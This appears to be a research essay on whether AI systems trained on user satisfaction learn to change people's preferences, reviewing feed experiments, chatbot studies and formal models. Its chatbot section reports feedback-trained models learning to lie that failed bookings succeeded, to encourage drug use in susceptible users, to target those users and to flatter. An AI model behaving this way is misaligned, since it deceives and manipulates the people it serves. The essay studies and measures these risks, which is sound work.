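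Inner coherence, reflective endorsement and epistemic integrity each do little on their own to rule out the soothing assistant. Alice began with a conflict between her appetite and her concern for her health, and soothing the concern improves her inner coherence by removing that conflict. Reflective endorsement uses her final preferences, as final reward does, and by those she is content. The assistant only stopped her from dwelling on the risk, so her beliefs about it are no less accurate than before and epistemic integrity holds too, though it would rule out an assistant that made her underestimate the danger.

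Bounded influence doesn't distinguish between the two assistants, since both move her preferences the same distance. As written, it also means that a lasting change will exceed any fixed budget over a long enough period, even if the change came from excellent teaching. Suppose Alice ends up 0.5 away from where she would otherwise have been, on some agreed scale, and stays there. The sum grows by 0.5 every week, so a budget of 10 runs out after 20 weeks.

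Kanwal and Tran intend the other limit, *δ*<sub>max</sub>, to restrict how fast preferences move. But *Δ*(*t*) measures the distance from the baseline, not the latest step. With *δ*<sub>max</sub> at 0.6, a jump of 0.5 in one day is within the limit, while a drift of 0.01 a day exceeds it after two months. Comparing each day's preferences with the previous day's would fix this. The formula also compares expected preferences, so it can miss a plan that is equally likely to push someone 0.5 in either direction, because the average stays the same.

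The remaining constraint is empowerment. Alice has given her assistant contradictory instructions, so it should be uncertain about what she wants. Protecting her ability to reconsider would count against soothing away the worry that might lead her to reconsider. Of the five constraints, this one is the most likely to rule out the assistant's soothing, but it is also the only one without an inequality to check.

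Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch and deliberately leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance and error, where to set the tolerances and which baseline to use. They suggest that the right baseline in education might be a human tutor. An honest reporter could estimate *Δ*(*t*) once someone had chosen the measure and the baseline, assuming the predictor represents preferences in a form that fits both. But these choices are normative, as Kanwal and Tran say, and whether a plan is allowed depends on them.

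Paternalism is a more serious objection, because filling in the details would not remove it. Kanwal and Tran describe a person who works long hours to support their family until the work damages family life. Restoring coherence may then mean revising the goal of earning more so that it serves the deeper commitment again. This assumes that family should take priority over ambition, and some people would say the opposite about their own lives. Kanwal and Tran also think that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that a system may have to intervene to preserve people's agency. This responds to the problem of adaptive preferences, but it also lets developers decide whose preferences are damaged enough to need correcting.

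The best defence is that a system with this much influence will shape people whatever its developers do, so it is better for them to state their choices openly than to leave them implicit in an engagement metric. This argument is convincing for an AI that selects what a whole town reads, but stating a choice openly doesn't establish who is entitled to make it.

For a personal assistant, the user could make some of the choices herself. Alice might let the assistant influence her with evidence but not by soothing her, and limit how far her tastes may move in a year. An honest reporter could check each plan against those terms, most of which are factual. But the assistant's developers would still have to decide in advance whether to treat a later request to relax the terms as a change of mind or as a result of the assistant's influence.

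## Whether optimised systems change what people want in practice

How often developers would face that decision depends on how readily a system trained to satisfy people changes what they want. If such changes are rare, or slight and brief, rewarding truthful reports of satisfaction may work well enough for most purposes. Researchers have run large experiments on social media feeds and smaller ones on chatbots, but few of these experiments measured preferences directly.

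Suppose Alice orders fast food after talking to her assistant. She may want it more than she used to, or she may now believe it is less harmful. Or her wants and beliefs may not have changed, and she ordered it because the assistant put it at the top of the menu. She could give the assistant a high rating in any of these cases, or if it flattered her. An honest reporter could tell these cases apart, but a study that records only her orders or ratings can't.

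To establish an influence incentive, a study has to show that people's preferences really changed and that the system scored higher because of the change. Field experiments rarely show the second.

### Social media feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. In others they cut reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertising. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as robust null effects on political attitudes, including polarisation. People given the chronological feed saw different political posts and used the platforms less. An honest reporter would have said that the ranked feed held people's attention better, and that replacing it did not change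 their politics on average.

However, switching a feed off doesn't undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, therefore tested switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before. The table shows the effects of switching, in percentage points, compared with staying on the same feed.

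| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and current-events questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. According to a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, political identities may take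 much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

The accounts people followed help explain why turning the algorithm on had an effect but turning it off did not. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. This complicates using inaction as a baseline. An honest reporter could truthfully say that little would change in what people want if the algorithm stopped today, but it might give a different answer if asked what they would want had the algorithm never run.

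The positive results come from the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and people who avoid the default may not be typical. The outcomes also mix several kinds of change. Putting inflation ahead of other issues is close to a preference, a view of the Trump investigations is closer to a belief, and following an account is behaviour. Engagement also rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but there is no evidence that the new opinions caused the rise. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and users may have found the promoted posts more engaging. The shift in opinion could then be a by-product that did not contribute to the rise in engagement.

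Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalisation and a reward for engagement jointly affected how polarised an audience became and how much extreme material it consumed. This is mostly evidence about behaviour. A 2025 YouTube experiment by Liu and colleagues found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues class this experiment with laboratory studies of simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

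Stray and colleagues tested feeds designed to change people. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and the others got one of five alternatives. One ranked compassionate or curious posts higher and insulting ones lower, and another inserted news from 95 credible sources.

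Together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the feeds reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues got a reduction of 2.1 points by moving hostile political posts down the feed.

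An honest reporter would have given developers reasons both for and against the new rankings. Users rated their experience 0.038 standard deviations worse, but spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X. Rewarding a system for users' experience would therefore have discouraged the new rankings, while rewarding it for time on X would have favoured them. Whether a system is rewarded for making people less hostile depends on which measure developers choose, and in this case both effects were tiny.

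### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Training a chatbot can produce many more ways of influencing people than training a feed, because a chatbot can write whatever message gets the best reaction from the person it is talking to, while a feed can only choose among existing posts.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this question with simulated users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Copies of the same model played the users. They also rated the chatbot with the equivalent of a thumbs up or down, except in one setting, where another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. The table sorts what the chatbot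 learned by the kind of change involved.

| Setting | Learned behaviour | What it changes | What an honest reporter would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourages drug use or theft that already tempts the user | The rating, perhaps behaviour | The user likes the advice, and it is dangerous |
| Booking a trip | Claims that a failed booking succeeded | A belief | There is no ticket |
| Booking a trip | Casts doubt on whether the trip is a good idea | Possibly a preference | There is no ticket, and the user may no longer want one |
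| Risky choices | Leaves out the drawbacks of, for example, taking up smoking | Beliefs and behaviour | The user doesn't know the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agrees strongly with whatever the user thinks | The rating | The user enjoys the agreement |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users respond well to harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained chatbots and the original model.

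Williams and colleagues tried to fix the booking chatbot by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which comes close to testing what an honest reporter would do. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which also left them content without a ticket. Using an honest reporter might well lead to the same result, because it would expose the lie but would also report truthfully that a user no longer wanted the trip.

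The parallel is partial. GPT-4o-mini judged whether conversations looked harmful and had no access to the chatbot's internal knowledge. The researchers counted messages that steered users away but didn't measure how much the simulated users still wanted to travel. A discouraging remark about the weather might give someone a false belief, which an honest reporter could catch.

All the feedback came from language models the researchers had prompted to respond in exploitable ways. Williams and colleagues think such responses are plausible for a minority of real people, and they call the setting about risky choices unrealistic. The conversations were also short. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two, so the experiment provides little evidence about campaigns that take months.

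Some evidence also comes from real people and products. Williams and colleagues cite a finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who check its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often increases when developers train models on people's preferences. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quotes a blog post in which a company said a chatbot had become sycophantic because a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs up and down, weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. These cases concern what people believe and which answers they reward, and none shows that anyone's preferences changed.

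### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

Later work has revised one of these findings. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what a chatbot learns when some users privately want validation but it can't tell which ones. The chatbot might still find a way to single them out, as in the therapy setting, or it might become more agreeable with everyone.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions set the reward. Between runs they varied only the share of users who wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from none to half. They then showed the chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The readers had found half of the posters at fault. The researchers counted how often the chatbot told a poster they weren't in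 the wrong without mentioning anything the poster had done wrong.

The original model did this for 34% of at-fault posters, and training without validation-seekers left that rate about the same. Each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty didn't measurably help. Across the runs where their share was about a quarter or a half, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request.

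Two quite different failures could produce this rise. The chatbot might have become worse at telling who was at fault, or it might tell as well as before and endorse people more readily. Zhang and colleagues separated these with signal-detection theory. Let *H* be the rate at which the chatbot endorses blameless posters and *F* the rate for at-fault posters, and let *z* convert a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

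*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *d′* measures how well the chatbot separates the two groups and *c* how reluctant it is to endorse anyone. Going from no validation-seekers to half lowered *c* by 0.46 and didn't lower *d′*. The original model's rates were 61% for blameless posters and 34% for at-fault ones. With *d′* unchanged, a fall of 0.46 in *c* would raise these to about 77% and 52%.

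When Zhang and colleagues let the chatbot see each user's goal during training, it went back to targeting susceptible users. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model had. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on visible signs of who is susceptible. A system with a strong predictor would usually have such signs, because predicting people's reactions requires modelling what each person is like.

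An honest reporter would handle this setting fairly well. It would report that a poster who asked for the truth and got reassurance didn't get what he wanted, even if he felt better, and that one who wanted only reassurance did. Each simulated user kept the same hidden goal throughout the conversation, so the study shows how training exploits wants that people already have, which is a different problem from giving them new ones.

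Some released chatbots show a similar pattern. Of six usable models trained for empathy with reinforcement learning, five were more likely than the models they started from to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs, because the released models also differ in data and training method. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two of the models would show the effect, and only one clearly did.

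### Conversations that nobody optimised to change values

People's priorities can also shift during a conversation with a chatbot that does not benefit from the change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner wants to stay. After each one, they wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

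The groups differed only at the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and a fourth read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

The main measure was personal focus, the weight people give to independence and achievement compared with tradition and concern for others. After the conversations, personal focus was 0.31 to 0.43 points higher than in the control group, on a scale where people rate each item from 1 to 6. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about the size of the effects researchers usually get when they deliberately try to shift people's values. By the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

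The fading is less complete than that comparison suggests. The control group's personal focus had been rising slowly, which accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing between the groups from the second dilemma to the third. The three chatbot groups' average values were still about three fifths as far from their starting point as they had been earlier. Even so, the results suggest that the chatbots' extra effect had largely gone within the session. The cause of that effect is also uncertain, because the conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the summary and gave people more time to reflect.

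If asked beforehand about one of these participants, an honest reporter would have said that the conversation would probably change what she prioritised while writing her advice, and that most of the change would soon fade. People often consult a chatbot just as they are making a decision, so a shift that lasts twenty minutes can determine whether someone accepts a job. But none of the chatbots was rewarded in the experiment for moving people towards personal focus, so this isn't evidence of an influence incentive.

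The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. They also cite studies in which dialogues with language models durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and people who wrote with a biased assistant came to share its opinions. Most of those writers didn't notice the influence, and warning them didn't reduce it.

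In all these studies, people either told the system what to argue for or built the bias in. The studies therefore show that chatbots can change people's judgments, but not that a system rewarded for satisfaction would learn to do this on its own. They do make it harder to argue that no plan for doing so exists. An honest reporter would answer most questions about a persuasive chat correctly, including whether its claims were true and whether the person still agreed two weeks later. The studies mostly measured beliefs and moral judgments, so they don't show how far the same methods would change someone's tastes or ambitions.

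### Whether people can steer the system back

Modest effects would matter even less if people could correct them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation but has much less control over how long she stays. In one example, a listener wants calm music while she works and finds a certain singer distracting but hard to turn off.

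Suppose, with invented numbers, that she plays ten songs on average once she starts on the singer and five once she starts on calm music. A platform that wants her to keep listening will keep offering the singer unless she refuses him more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so steering the platform is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users can align the algorithm with their own interests if they plan beyond a critical horizon, and otherwise end up serving its objective. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens this horizon considerably.

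Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, let opinions themselves change. In the version without a social network, a user who clicks on recommendation *u* moves from opinion *x*<sub>*k*</sub> to

*x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *αx*<sub>0</sub> + *βx*<sub>*k*</sub> + (1 − *α* − *β*)*u*,

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is her original opinion. If she doesn't click, the recommendation drops out and the other two weights grow to fill its place. A cautious user clicks less often each time she finds that her opinion has moved too far from *x*<sub>0</sub>.

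With *α* = 0.4, *β* = 0.3, an original opinion of 0 and a platform that always recommends 1, the opinion of a user who clicks every time settles at about 0.43. If she then stops clicking, it falls to 0.18 after one step and 0.08 after two. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that holding back from clicking in this way can limit drift, and that a user who cares enough about keeping her opinions is better off doing so.

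Both models assume that users still have their original interests or opinions to return to. Shirali's users keep the same interests throughout a session. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's users remember their original opinions, care about keeping them and drift back towards them whenever they stop clicking. A resident of the river town who has come to love the port meets none of these conditions, and she would click to get more about the port. The models give good reason to expect people to resist influence that they notice and dislike, but they don't cover people who have come to like the result.

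### How much the small effects prove

There is some reason to think the danger is small. Several large changes to real feeds had no detectable effect on people's attitudes. Where feeds did shift opinions, the shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and people's party affiliations stayed the same. Stray and colleagues add that users generally adjust to a new algorithm over about three months, so their six-month experiment probably captured most of the effect their feeds would have on an individual.

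But that argument applies to an algorithm that stays the same. The five rankings in the experiment chose posts by fixed criteria, such as how compassionate or newsworthy they were, and didn't learn which posts changed a particular person. A system that searches for whatever raises satisfaction could keep trying new approaches after the old ones stopped working. The field effect might also be larger on phones, where most people use social media and where the browser extension didn't work.

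Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest. The average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues detected with more than nine thousand people. The X experiment, with far fewer people in the group that showed an effect, would have almost no chance of detecting it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target such a minority, though only in simulation.

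People's own reports are also an uncertain check. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of a chatbot didn't predict how much their values had changed. Asking people later whether they approve of a change is no more reliable, because the influence may also have produced their approval.

None of this shows that the danger is large. Critics of the field experiments can dismiss almost any null result by saying that a stronger optimiser or a longer campaign would have had an effect, but they need some evidence for that. So far, the evidence supports only the narrow claim that systems trained on people's reactions readily learn to exploit beliefs and ratings, at least with simulated users, and that conversations and feeds can slightly shift real people's opinions and priorities. It is still unknown whether a system trained for true satisfaction would learn to produce such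 shifts in real people.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of the studies above trained a system on truthful reports of satisfaction while letting it change what people wanted. Researchers could try this first with simulated users. They wouldn't need an honest reporter, because they can read a simulated user's true state from the program.

With modest changes, Williams and colleagues' booking setting could test the argument that optimised systems change what people want. Each user would have a hidden score for how much she wants the trip, and the chatbot's messages could raise or lower it. The reward would depend on that score and on whether she really had a ticket, so lying about the booking would not increase the reward. The booking tool would sometimes work after a few tedious attempts and sometimes only after dozens. If the argument is right, the chatbot should keep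 trying when booking is easy and talk users out of their trips more often as booking gets harder.

Simulated users are only as easy to influence as their programmers make them, so realistic effect sizes have to come from people. The test should use preferences that people don't mind changing, such as their taste in music. Volunteers would agree in advance that an assistant might influence their taste, without knowing which version of it they had. The assistant could please them by searching a large catalogue for music they already like, or by getting them to like what was easiest to find. The researchers would restrict the catalogue for some volunteers, which should make changing their taste a more useful strategy for the assistant.

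| Version of the assistant | What earns reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The volunteer's thumbs up or down | Shows what ordinary training does |
| True satisfaction | How well the music suits the volunteer's present taste | Stands in for an honest reporter |
| Starting taste | How well the music suits the taste measured at the start | Removes the gain from changing taste |
| No learning | Nothing | Shows how taste drifts anyway |
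| Persuasion | Moving the volunteer towards a genre chosen by the researchers | Shows whether the assistant can change taste at all |

The researchers would have to measure volunteers' current taste without relying on the ratings given to the assistant. They could use blind listening tests and ask volunteers to give up small payments for the albums they prefer. To rule out deception, they would also check what volunteers believed about the music and how the assistant chose it.

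The main comparison is between the assistant rewarded for true satisfaction and the one rewarded according to volunteers' starting taste. If taste moves further with the first, the difference is largest where the catalogue is restricted, and nobody holds false beliefs about the music, then the first assistant will have found a way to change preferences under truthful reporting. If the two don't differ, the result is reassuring only if the persuasion version did change volunteers' taste. Otherwise the first assistant might have lacked the skill to do so.

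Such a study would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people for each version, and detecting a difference of 0.027 takes about 21,500, assuming one measurement per person, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Repeated measurements would reduce these numbers, but researchers would need extra people to find out whether the assistant had singled out a few susceptible people. They would also have to test everyone again several months after people stopped using the assistant.

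Taste in music is probably easier to change than political or moral commitments. Researchers could hardly run the same test on those commitments, since it would mean letting the assistant change them. They could instead vary the assistant's skill and the length of the study, and see whether the shift in musical taste keeps growing with either.
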